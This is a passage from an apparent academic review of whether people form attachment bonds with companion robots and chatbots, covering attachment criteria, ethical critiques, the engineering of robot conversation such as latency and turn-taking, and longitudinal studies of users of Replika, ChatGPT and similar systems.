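Mitchell and Jeon choose not to apply Ainsworth's criteria strictly. They argue that a strict definition would leave out many of the ties people have with robots, and that even weak ties affect whether people are satisfied with a robot and keep using it. A household robot may need only a weak tie. They prefer the spectrum that Rabb and colleagues proposed, which is based on four marks of attachment. These are seeking closeness, distress at separation, comfort under threat and confidence to explore. The spectrum runs from people who show all four to a high degree to people who show only a few, or only traces of all four.

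Khan and Blagrove accept that most ties with robots are weak, but reply that researchers should give weaker ties their own names, as the table does, rather than call them all "attachment". They also reject the single scale because its components do not rise and fall together. One owner might enjoy a robot's company every day but never turn to it when upset, while another might ignore it for weeks and then talk to it during a panic attack. The scale could give both the same middling score, though losing the robot would affect them very differently.

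This is a good argument against a single scale, but degree still matters. Two owners may both have an affectional tie, yet one may miss the robot for an afternoon while the other grieves for months. Khan and Blagrove's categories put both in the same group. A company that wants to know who will keep up a subscription needs to tell them apart, which it could do by measuring each component separately.

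The strict criteria also require more than the second premise does. People can have the sense of a relationship with a robot, and keep it for years because of that, without seeking it out when they feel threatened or showing any change in cortisol. The lack of a proven bond therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it does rule out the stronger claim, common in paper titles, that science has already shown people bonding with robots the way they bond with each other.

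### A robot with a copied memory

Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion robot every evening for two years, and its motors are wearing out. For the same price, the company will either repair it or replace it with an identical robot that has a complete copy of its memory, including her sister's name and which jokes she hates.

If she refuses the replacement, she seems to be selective about this particular machine, since the copy is otherwise the same. Khan and Blagrove, who propose a similar experiment, count a preference for the original as selectivity if it persists after the history has been transferred. They would still need to rule out other motives, such as doubt that the copying worked, so she should spend some weeks with both robots before choosing. Refusal also would not show that the robot calms or comforts her, since many people would refuse a perfect replica of their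 wedding ring.

If she accepts the copy, she may care about the robot's persona, meaning its character and the history they share, or she may be happy with any robot of that model. Offering her an identical robot with a blank memory would show which. If she takes the copy but not the blank one, she cares about the persona. If she would take either, she likes having this kind of robot but isn't attached to a particular one. Khan and Blagrove add a third option, the original robot with its memory erased. Choosing that over the copy would mean the machine itself mattered more to her than its memory.

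After Sony ended support for its older Aibo robot dogs in 2014, some owners paid outside firms to repair their own dogs instead of adopting a working replacement. Paying for repairs is better evidence of attachment than a questionnaire answer, but nobody controlled what the replacements offered, so we can't tell whether these owners loved the machine itself or its history.

A company that can copy a persona into a second robot can also copy it into a phone. If the woman is just as content with the phone, the conversation was sustaining the tie and she doesn't need the robot. That would count against the third premise, that a body adds something. If she accepts a new robot but not the phone, she needs a body but not this particular one. That result would suit manufacturers, who could replace worn-out units without breaking the tie. If she accepts only the original robot, a fault that nobody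 can repair would end the relationship and leave her bereaved.

The example also shows a gap in the definition. Ainsworth required the partner to be a unique individual but didn't say whether the body or the history made them unique. With people she didn't need to, because the two stay together. Khan and Blagrove lean towards treating the individual machine as the unique partner. They regard a persona as easy to duplicate, and they put more trust in the person's bodily response because they argue that a transferable persona cannot produce a bodily change that depends on one specific agent. But the woman's heart might slow just as much with the copy.

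Some of Khan and Blagrove's own evidence suggests that people bond with the persona rather than the physical unit. They cite users of companion apps who felt they had lost a specific individual when an update changed its personality, although no physical unit had disappeared. The persona is the only thing a user of a companion chatbot could be selective about, and Khan and Blagrove do not require a physical body for a bond. Researchers could avoid the problem by running the test twice and reporting separately whether a person prefers a particular unit and whether they prefer a particular persona.

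### The dispute over one-sided relationships

A person's bond with a robot can be real and still be a bad thing to encourage. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) reports that some researchers prefer to speak of one-sided bonds rather than human-robot relationships, because people invest emotionally in robots without expecting anything back. Critics think this imbalance is the main problem.

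Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, used the term "relational artifacts" for machines that appear to have states of mind and invite people to look after them. ELIZA's users had to imagine a mind behind the text. A robot pet requires less imagination because it seems to want attention, and people come to care about what they look after. In a 2007 paper, Turkle described taking her 14-year-old daughter to see live Galápagos tortoises at a museum. The animals hardly moved, and her daughter thought robots would have done just as well. Turkle feared that people were losing the sense that it matters whether a companion is alive. She called this a "crisis of authenticity", a phrase that Banks and Li apply to the wider criticism of machine companions. Khan and Blagrove's procedure can test whether ties to such machines resemble ties to people or pets, or form a category of their own, but not whether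 authenticity is worth caring about.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The march of the robot dogs* (2002) that owners benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extended the argument to the care of older people. They imagined a home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who need never deal with anyone from outside except relatives or community workers. They called it "actually unethical" to try to substitute robot simulacra for genuine social interaction.

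Sparrow (2015) argues in *Robots in aged care* that even if the residents are happy, welfare also has objective elements. These include respect and recognition, which he thinks a robot cannot give. Someone who thinks a good life consists entirely of good experiences will reject this argument, and no study of robots could settle the disagreement.

The claim about delusion is easier to challenge, since many owners know they have bought a machine. In a doctoral thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend from users who only imagine it as part of a game of make-believe. Hornsby calls only the first group deluded, and finds different ethical concerns in each case. The old experiments on politeness to computers also suggest that people can respond socially without any false belief. That weakens the charge of deception, but it also means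 that telling people "this is only a machine" may not change how they respond. Khan and Blagrove similarly argue that disclosure can correct a false belief but won't help someone whose body has come to depend on the robot's presence.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody meant it to, when its looks and behaviour lead them to overestimate what it can do or to think that it feels. The harm comes from what follows, such as misplaced trust or leaving vulnerable people in the robot's care. This objection is stronger than Sparrow's because researchers can check it by asking what users believe about a robot and seeing whether they trust it with things it cannot do.

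In a 2016 essay on robot friends, the philosopher Alexis Elder recommended watching for patients who might mistake a robot for a real friend and, where possible, choosing designs unlikely to fool them. Elder gave Paro, a robot seal, as a good example because few people meet seals in ordinary life, whereas a realistic robot baby could confuse some older patients. Language models make this advice harder to follow, because a robot that holds a fluent conversation is doing something only people did until recently, even if it looks like a lamp or a seal.

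In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people could have real friendships with robots. His standard is Aristotle's highest form of friendship, in which friends wish each other well for their own sake and admire each other's character. Critics object that a robot cannot meet this standard because it has no inner life. Danaher replies that people cannot observe a human friend's inner life either. They infer goodwill from what the friend consistently does, and he argues that it would be inconsistent to demand more of a robot that behaved the same way for long enough. He regards the shortcomings of present robots as technical problems that engineers may overcome.

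The weak point is the inference from kind behaviour to caring. When a human friend says something kind, the best explanation is usually that the friend cares. A language model learns from what people write, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it cared, which makes its kind words much weaker evidence. Its conduct over time also depends on a company that can change its character overnight. Danaher could reply that upbringing shapes people's kindness too, and that illness can change a friend's character, but a human friend's goodwill does not normally depend on a supplier with a commercial interest in the friendship.

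Danaher also makes a more modest claim, which survives this objection. He argues that even if robots cannot be friends in Aristotle's highest sense, they can fill other roles that friends fill and complement friendships between people. Aristotle also recognised friendships based on pleasure or usefulness, and a robot that is good company could offer something similar without anyone having to settle whether it cares. This is enough to support the case for companion robots, provided that they do complement human company. The Sparrows' nursing home illustrates what happens if they replace it, and Khan and Blagrove warn that care providers could use evidence of bonds with robots to justify cutting staff.

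## How a language model lets a robot hold a conversation

A language model supplies a robot's words, but the robot also has to hear what someone says, detect when the person has finished, speak the reply and move its face and body to match. A fault in any of these steps can spoil a good reply, so the second premise depends on much more than the model.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a woman tells her companion robot, "My sister is coming on Saturday," pauses for a second and adds, "if the trains are running." Most robots that use language models process what she says with a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade.

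The microphone picks up her voice along with the television and the robot's own noise. In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) added a separate set of microphones to their robot because its fans could interfere with the recording. Speech-recognition software then converts the sound into text. Newer systems do this while she is still talking, so most of the transcript is ready when she stops.

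Another program has to detect whether the woman has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. A short wait makes the robot answer during her pause and miss the part about the trains, while a long one delays every reply. Newer systems also estimate whether the words so far form a complete thought. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling robot for young children that uses both methods. It ends the child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or half a second after a detector classifies the turn as complete. Even this rule would probably cut the woman off, because "My sister is coming on Saturday" is a complete sentence.

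The language model receives the transcript, the earlier turns of the conversation and instructions about the robot's character, and writes a reply. Speech-synthesis software turns the reply into sound and can start before the model has finished writing. ELLA begins to speak as soon as the first piece of audio is ready. Before Antony and colleagues made this and other changes, children in the first home workshops waited about ten seconds for an answer, and many talked over the robot or lost interest.

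A robot's movements have to fit the conversation. ELLA's language model picks a facial expression and a gesture from a fixed list for each thing the robot says, with rough timings, and the robot performs them as it speaks. The fixed list limits variety but keeps the planning fast and reliable. Reacting while someone else is talking is harder. Irfan and colleagues' robot did not analyse speech until the person had stopped, so it smiled and raised its eyebrows at random as it listened, and could have smiled at sad news.

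### The time budget

People in conversation usually leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds (ms) between turns, although producing speech takes over 600 ms, according to Levinson and Torreira's (2015) *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. Listeners seem to manage this by predicting when the speaker will finish and preparing their answer in advance. The gap may be even shorter, since the research review *Human turn-taking development* cites an average of 59 ms across 24 languages.

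*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) treats a machine's delay in replying as the sum of the times needed to detect the end of the speaker's turn, finish the transcript, get the first words from the model, synthesise the first sound and play it. In *Voice-Light*, Braun (2026) measured most of these times in an experimental voice system without a robot body. The figures below come mainly from 13 turns for which Braun had a complete record.

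| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Deciding that the speaker has finished | 502 ms |
| First word from the language model | 336 ms |
| First synthesised sound | 444 ms |
| Delivery to the listener's browser | 95 ms |
| Total if each stage waited for the one before | 1,377 ms |
| Wait actually measured | 836 ms |

The measured wait is shorter than the total because the stages overlap. Voice-Light starts preparing a reply after at most about 160 ms of silence, before it has determined that the turn is over, and discards the reply if the speaker adds more words. The first audio was ready after a median of 667 ms in the nine turns where it could use a reply prepared early, against 1,513 ms in the other four. Braun warns that those four turns may have been harder. Speech recognition adds little to the wait because it runs while the system is still determining whether the speaker has finished.

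A wait of 836 ms is about four times the human gap, and it came from a favourable test in which one person talked to a small language model on dedicated hardware. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports a mean of 625 ms for another experimental cascade. Systems built from commercial parts can be much slower. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played recorded speech to three automated agents that negotiate freight rates, and timed the answers from the listener's side. The faster of the two cascades among them had a median wait of 1,807 ms, about nine times the human gap, when it only had to talk. When it also had to use another program, for example to check a price, the median rose by about a second. A robot that looked up the sister's trains would face a similar delay.

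How quickly the slower cascade replied depended heavily on detecting the end of a turn. Its detector usually took 578 ms, but in 31% of replies it failed to detect that the recorded speaker had finished and waited the full 2.5 seconds. More sophisticated detectors do not always help. When Braun tested an earlier version of Voice-Light's trained detector on real conversations, it detected only 13% of finished turns before a time limit, while a rule based on silence detected 96% and cut people off no more often.

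Popoca Moran and colleagues also found that the two cascades' own logs understated the listener's wait by 9% and 22%, mostly because they left out the time the sound spent travelling. Response times that companies publish may be too low for the same reason. Machines are allowed longer to reply than people are, however. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, classes a reply as late only after 2.75 seconds, or four seconds if the agent has to use another program.

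### Models that take in and produce speech

Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, without separate programs for speech recognition, text generation and speech synthesis. This lets them use information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice. Many are also full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they speak. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a delay of about 300 ms for one such model, which is close to human timing.

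Much of that advantage can disappear in use. The third agent that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested ran on GPT-Live, a direct speech model from OpenAI. According to its timestamps, the model began to answer after 800 ms, but the listener waited a median of 2,445 ms, mainly because the audio had to make a round trip through OpenAI's service. Over all replies, its lead over the faster cascade was too small to distinguish from zero. A robot that relies on a distant server would have a similar problem, while one that runs the model at home needs more expensive hardware.

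GPT-Live was better at understanding speech, getting 3% of spoken sums of money wrong, compared with about 13% for each cascade. It also coped better with backchannels, the small sounds such as "uh-huh" that people make to show they are listening. Both cascades stopped talking at almost every one. The equivalent in a home would be a robot that stopped telling a story whenever its owner murmured "mm". In 5 of their 30 test calls, the cascades also treated an "ok" spoken over the agent as acceptance of the deal, which GPT-Live never did.

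Direct models have not solved turn-taking, though. *SPEARBench* (2026), a test of how natural such models sound, found that most full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at once, answered more slowly than models that cannot. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 interrupted the speaker in 24% of dialogues, though usually for less than half a second. *DuplexSLA* reports that openly available full-duplex models failed badly on pauses unless their developers had trained them specifically to handle them. Direct models are also harder to repair, because developers cannot inspect or adjust each stage separately.

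### A companion robot with older adults

Irfan and colleagues' trial shows how these faults affect a conversation. They connected GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, to the Furhat robot and tested it with 34 Swedish-speaking adults aged 66 to 86. The robot ran without a human operator, and participants could talk about anything they liked.

In the first study, in autumn 2022, six people spoke to the robot in English for 4 to 13 minutes. It interrupted each of them 14 times on average. Some paused for longer than its 1.2-second limit while they thought or searched for an English word. Others did not realise it had stopped listening. The model took two to three seconds to reply, so people started talking again to fill the silence, and the robot did not hear them.

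Small errors could derail the whole conversation. When one woman said she read a lot, the software transcribed something about "locks", and the robot kept asking her to explain them. With another participant, the robot made the same remark, about swimming in the sea, 12 times in a row until an experimenter restarted it.

Before the second study, in March 2023, Irfan and colleagues switched to Swedish and a newer version of the model, and lengthened the silence limit to 1.8 seconds. They also made a red light come on whenever the robot was not listening, and had the robot look away while it waited for the model's reply, as a person does when thinking. Twenty-eight new participants each talked to the robot for about seven minutes. Interruptions fell to 3.2 per conversation. Irfan and colleagues credit the light and the gaze, but they made all the changes at once, so the study cannot show which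 helped. The shorter conversations explain little of the drop, since the rate per minute also fell by about 70%.

People now asked the robot for more practical help, which exposed other faults. The robot gave false or outdated information in 11 of the 28 conversations. It invented details about a restaurant and a bus timetable, and said the weather was sunny during a snowstorm. One participant began to doubt what they already knew after hearing a wrong date for a television series.

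The robot also brought conversations to a halt. In five of them, replies such as "That is good to know" left people unsure how to respond, and in seven it tried to say goodbye early. It could not respond to signs that a person was losing interest, because it saved its estimates of people's emotions for later analysis and did not pass them to the model. Irfan and colleagues recommend that future robots detect a person's engagement and adapt to it. Most participants (57%) did not think the robot was ready for their homes.

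GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and some of these faults have become less common. Researchers did not record ELLA or RoboCafé, a coffee-serving robot, repeating the same sentence endlessly. Speech recognition has probably improved too. Irfan and colleagues' software got about a third of the Swedish words wrong, partly because people spoke when it was not listening. The systems that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested had error rates of 1% to 6%, but on clear recordings of a single speaker.

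Interruptions and slow replies have persisted. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026), a review of robots that use language models and similar systems, reports that false statements have persisted too. Many of the robots in the review ran on older models, so it does not show how often the latest models make false statements. Outdated information is the easiest fault to fix, because a robot can look up the weather or a bus timetable, but each lookup delays the reply.

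### ELLA at home and RoboCafé in public

Antony and colleagues placed ELLA, a small robot with an animated face and moving arms, in the homes of ten children aged four to six for eight days. It told short stories about subjects the children liked, asked questions about the stories and taught each child four words that the parents had chosen. On average, each child used it on 5.9 of the eight days, for about 1.4 hours in total. The children learned an average of 2.6 of their four words, although the study had no comparison group.

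Most of the recorded breakdowns began with speech recognition. ELLA could not tell one speaker from another, so a television or a talkative brother could disrupt the conversation. Some families moved the robot to a bedroom or hushed the other children. ELLA sometimes treated a correct answer as wrong, or said goodbye and shut down after a child had asked for another story. When a transcription error caused it to shut down on a four-year-old whom the researchers call Andrew, he decided that he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me."

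ELLA also interrupted children and replied too late to keep a conversation going. A girl was describing a roller coaster at Disney World when the robot cut in to explain what an adventure was. When another girl ran off to fetch her toy axolotl to show the robot, ELLA remarked that she seemed to be thinking about the story, because it based its live replies on speech alone.

RoboCafé, a robot arm that makes coffee and chats with customers, had different problems. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot took 148 orders from 108 people over 12 days in a university building. The researchers had designed it to talk to one customer at a time, but 46% of orders involved a group. The robot could not tell which member of a group was speaking. When five friends placed five orders within 16 minutes, it began a new conversation with each.

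One customer told the robot to stop speaking and then switched off its loudspeaker. The software kept generating replies and recording them as spoken. Voice-Light avoids this kind of error by adding words to its record of a conversation only after the listener's browser confirms that it has played them. A robot could similarly use its own microphone to check that its voice is audible.

People also talked to RoboCafé less when they came back. They said something that the robot answered on 84% of first visits but only 50% of return visits. The robot did not respond to most small talk on half of the days, including all of the last week, when return visits were more likely, so the drop may not be due to fading novelty. Three regulars also made more than half of the return visits, so the figures are weak evidence about customers in general.

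### Memory and persona

A robot that answers well is good company for one evening. To seem like the same companion the next day, it also needs some way to retain information from past conversations, because a language model keeps no record of them.

The usual solution is to store notes. After each conversation, Irfan and colleagues' software had the model summarise new information about the person and saved the summary in a file. At the next meeting, it would add the file to the model's instructions so the robot could greet the person by name and ask what they had been doing. Once the notes are too long to include in full, the software has to search for the relevant ones, and it may miss an important note or retrieve one that is out of date.

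Memory also fails if the robot attaches it to the wrong person. RoboCafé filed its summaries under the email address each customer typed when ordering. It recognised only 16 of 40 return visits, because people mistyped their addresses or made them up. Its most frequent customer typed different gibberish every time, so the robot greeted this person as a stranger on each visit. A home robot has fewer people to tell apart, but it still has to keep track of whether the wife or the husband hates a particular joke.

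Keeping the notes correct is also difficult. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a companion chatbot for 14 days. It stored their recurring worries, their corrections and how its earlier advice had worked out. Participants rated the conversations as more helpful over time, and the chatbot seemed more personal when it remembered their experiences. But it sometimes forgot corrections and repeated its advice. Forgetting a correction may be worse than having no memory, since the person has already made the effort to explain.

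Developers usually give a robot its persona by including a written description in the model's instructions every time. Irfan and colleagues first described the robot as a companion that tried to learn about people's interests. They also let it save what it said about itself and reuse it with other users. As a result, the robot asked people about subjects that earlier participants had raised, and its manner changed from one person to the next. Three of the six participants had concerns about privacy. For the second study, the researchers kept the persona constant, renamed the robot Linda and made its character more empathetic.

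When Linda was given a fixed description, 71% of participants found its answers consistent, but 57% did not think it had a personality. Irfan and colleagues suggest that this was because it lacked a background and memories of its own. Developers could write some, but a robot that reminisces about childhood holidays raises the problem of deception again. The persona can also change if the company replaces the underlying model, even if the written description stays the same, as users of companion apps discovered.

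### Follow-up questions and speaking first

Follow-up questions make a robot seem interested. A language model can produce them easily, but conversation also depends on when the robot stays on a subject and when it offers something of its own. In Irfan and colleagues' first study, the robot asked about favourite books and films, often changed the subject abruptly and had little to say when people asked about its own tastes. Four of the six participants found the conversation superficial. After the researchers told the model to be an active listener, people had to choose 71% of the topics, and some worried about what to say.

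Newer models know far more, but people may expect more from them. Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues are testing Robin, a voice assistant without a robot body, with older people in an assisted living community (*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, 2027). A former English teacher complained that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a series of study guides.

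A language model writes only when another program sends it input, so a robot that starts conversations also needs a trigger, such as a time of day or a person entering the room, and a rule for deciding whether to speak. The model then supplies the words. RoboCafé greeted customers when their orders arrived and stopped initiating conversations when they stepped away. Robin checks in twice a day, at times its users choose, with news of the weather or local activities. ELLA does not speak until someone presses its button. According to the parents' diaries, adults prompted 34 of its sessions and children started 16.

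The hard part is deciding when the robot should speak. A greeting can be welcome at breakfast and irritating during a phone call, and the robot may not be able to distinguish the two situations. It also gets little feedback. Zubatiy and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't answer Robin may have heard all she needed or may have missed the message entirely. Fixed times chosen by the user avoid many unwanted interruptions but make the robot seem more like an alarm clock than a friend who has just thought of something to say.

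### Which parts of the second premise are engineering

Most of the faults in the chain of programs are now engineering problems. Developers can measure how long a robot takes to reply, how often it interrupts, whether it can tell speakers apart and whether it remembers a correction. Experimental systems already reply much faster than some commercial ones, though faster replies may make a robot more expensive to run. Many of the failures in these trials happened before or after the language model ran, which supports Skuler's view that the model is one necessary part among several.

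Other limits come from choices about privacy. Pineda and colleagues decided against using face recognition to identify their regulars because storing people's faces raised problems of consent. A robot in a living room would raise the same problem with every visitor. In Irfan and colleagues' second study, 71% of participants wanted the robot to remember their conversations and 54% worried about privacy and data collection, so at least a quarter did both. Better software alone can't give those people complete memory and complete privacy.

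Better accuracy may not make people feel understood, either. Quan and colleagues compared their chatbot's estimates of people's emotions with the people's own reports, and found that accuracy had little to do with whether they felt understood. Participants felt understood when the chatbot asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings. A robot might therefore give a convincing sense of understanding while misjudging how someone feels. That supports the second premise, but it should worry anyone who relies on the robot for advice.

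These trials also leave open the central question of whether people come to feel that they are in a continuing relationship with a robot. Irfan and colleagues' participants met their robot once, so it never used its memory of them, and the children had ELLA for only eight days. Engineers cannot settle the question by making the conversation smoother, because the answer depends on how people respond over months.

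## Evidence that people form bonds with conversational machines

Few researchers have followed people and their conversational machines for months. The three most useful studies of change over time lasted three to five weeks, and all used text chatbots rather than robots. More evidence comes from people who used a machine that a company later changed or withdrew. None of these studies covers all four questions in Khan and Blagrove's procedure: whether a person has a lasting tie, whether it is to one particular machine, whether that machine regulates the person's state, and whether it gives security.

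### People who had not asked for a companion

People who download a companion chatbot usually want company already, so it is hard to tell whether the conversation produced the bond. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) avoided this problem in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* by recruiting 183 adults through an online research platform and randomly assigning them to two groups. One group chatted by text with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the other played word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for regular use, so both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished.

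The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group wanted company more after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this temporary difference as a wish to connect with other people. But participants reported only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company, so the chats may have made them want more chats.

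Participants' responses varied around the averages. They rated how far Replika could feel, plan and act morally, whether it was conscious, and how humanlike it seemed. Those who wanted company more on the first day tended to see it as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with seeing it that way (0.03). People who saw Replika as more humanlike also tended to report that it had a larger effect on their social lives (0.52) and that the effect was good. In the researchers' statistical model, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect. Participants with poorer mental health, more loneliness and lower self-esteem did not report larger effects than other participants.

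This is a plausible account of why one person takes to a chatbot and another doesn't, but the experiment does not prove it. Guingrich and Graziano randomised who got the chatbot, not how humanlike people thought it was. Someone who enjoyed the chats might rate Replika as both more humanlike and more helpful, without either opinion causing the other. Seeing it as humanlike was also unrelated to scores on a separate social health scale. Some participants attributed a mind to the word games too, and those who did so more tended to report larger social effects (0.33).

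Four weeks after the payments stopped, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, only 14 had used the chatbot again, while 40 had gone back to the word games. Six were still using the chatbot, and 26 were still playing the word games.

The follow-up is the closest this study comes to testing for a lasting bond, because by then nobody was paying people to talk to Replika and some of the novelty had worn off. The comparison with word games is a little unfair, since those games offer a new puzzle every day and people can be fond of a friend they see less often than they play a game. But 51 of the 65 people in the chatbot group had not talked to Replika at all since the study ended, so they probably had not formed a bond of any strength. The 14 who went back may have formed one, or may just have found Replika entertaining.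 The study did not test whether they preferred their own Replika to another chatbot, or whether it calmed them under stress.

### How far attachment grows

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found more sign of a growing bond. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which makes one of the four chatbots they tested. Over five weeks in summer 2024, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters, such as stress at work or trouble in a relationship. The suggested activities also included trying to make friends with the AI. A comparison group of 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. Every week, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt attached to the AI.

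Agreement with feeling attached rose by 61% in the active group and by 28% in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points. The margin of error runs from 2 to 64 points, so the true difference could be very small or very large. The percentages also make the change look larger than it was, because moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" on the five-point scale doubles a person's score. On average, participants disagreed that they felt attached (2.58 out of 5), although 36 of the 89 active users agreed by the end. Active users also rated the chatbot assigned to them, while the comparison group rated AI in general, and people may find it easier to feel attached to one chatbot they use daily than to a whole technology.

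By the end, 45 of the active users had raised their attachment rating. But 21 of those 45 disagreed in the exit survey that they had developed an emotional attachment. They said that the AI's style was unnatural, especially in a text-only interface, that its emotional intelligence was limited and that they had no shared experiences with it. Another 18 said that they had become attached, and six of them described the AI as a friend.

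People evidently mean different things by "attached". Someone who relies on ChatGPT for advice might be attached to it in much the same way as a cook is to a favourite knife. In this study, 45 people's attachment ratings rose, but only 18 of them also called the tie emotional. Many published claims about bonding rest on a single questionnaire score, which can therefore overstate how many people are forming an emotional bond.

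A few participants described stronger feelings. One cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT at the end of the study and expected to miss it deeply. This person had also turned to it after a very bad fight with their partner, and thought that without it "I would have spiraled a bit". Distress at separation is a sign of a bond, and seeking comfort from someone when upset, or using them as a safe haven, is one of the marks of security. However, the researchers had told participants to take their struggles to the AI. That instruction may also explain why about a third of the active users, compared with 8% of the comparison group, agreed that AI was a primary source of emotional support for them. A proper test of security would let people choose where to turn for support.

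Active users grew more comfortable asking AI for help with stress, health and social problems, but slightly less comfortable seeking companionship from it. Many of them seem to have wanted the support without the relationship. Attachment grew less among people who already used AI more than once a week before the study. Some of the growth may have been due to novelty, or these people may already have become attached before the study began. Self-reported dependence on AI did not rise more in the active group than in the comparison group.

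Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study of an older chatbot, Mitsuku, which used prewritten rules. In the study, 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with it over three weeks. They liked it less as time went on, told it less about themselves and did not come to see it as a friend. Attachment rose in Chandra and colleagues' study, and the contrast supports the idea that language models can hold people's interest where scripted conversation loses it. The comparison is loose because the studies addressed different questions and Mitsuku's users spent far less time with it. Also, most of the people assigned to Replika, which runs on a language model too, still stopped using it after the study ended.

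Bonds seem stronger among people who sought out an AI companion. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study that followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships formed gradually, as human ones do. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) draws on 18 interviews to describe a similar progression from first contact to escalation and bonding. These studies describe what relationships with chatbots are like, but they can't show how common such relationships are among people who try a chatbot.

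### One companion or any companion

A person can talk to a chatbot every day for a year and still be happy to swap it for another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this point, although the study had another purpose. The researchers surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.ai, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Then 110 of them began talking once a week to a plain chatbot built for the study. It ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, had brief instructions to listen and respond as a companion, and could draw on earlier sessions. After each session, people answered the same questions about this chatbot that they had answered about their own companion.

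The gaps below show how many points higher people rated their own companion on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship, including whether the companion is irreplaceable | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |
| Expected distress if unable to use it | 0.65* | 0.65* | 0.73* | 0.64* |

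By the third week, people's attachment ratings no longer clearly differed between their own companion and a chatbot they had met three times. Hwang and colleagues conclude that as few as four sessions can produce the kind of relationship people have with their own companions. The other two measures suggest otherwise, because people still regarded their own companion as harder to replace and expected to mind more if they lost it, as they would if they were attached to that particular agent.

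The narrowing gap in attachment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only 84 people took part in the fourth week, and those less engaged with the new chatbot were more likely to drop out, so the later averages come mostly from people who liked it. The gap could also be real even though it was too small to be statistically significant.

The first-week scores are harder to attribute to a relationship, because the attachment gap was already small after a single session. People's ratings of their own companion also strongly predicted their ratings of the new one. A high attachment score may therefore partly measure how readily someone warms to chatbots in general. To account for this, anyone testing a robot would need to have owners rate an unfamiliar robot as well as their own.

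Rating a chatbot takes little effort, and nobody in this study had to give up one chatbot for the other, so people who resist a replacement provide better evidence. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 posts and comments about companions that people had made from ChatGPT. Updates to the underlying model could change a companion's behaviour, and users worked to preserve the relationship, for instance by writing instructions about how the companion should behave. They would have had no reason to do this if any fluent chatbot would have satisfied them, so they cared which persona they talked to.

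In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the older model as an option. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of the posts, and The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that users experienced the loss much as they would the death of a friend. Many protesters wanted the old model back even though they still had a capable chatbot from the same company in the same app. But the new model reportedly had a colder manner, so they may have missed warmth in general more than one particular companion. To find out which they missed more, OpenAI would have had to offer some of them a model with the old manner and no memory of them.

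### When a software companion changes

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who treated two chatbot updates as natural experiments. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The other update was GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced in advance. The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

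| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | 25 points |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | 13 points |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, with users describing their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". The rise was larger for Replika, which fits the idea that people react more strongly when they use a product for intimacy. But the two updates also differed in other ways. Replika's update took away something specific without warning, while OpenAI's changed the general manner of an assistant that many people used for work. Among posts about the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, though these figures are based on the words used in posts, not on diagnoses.

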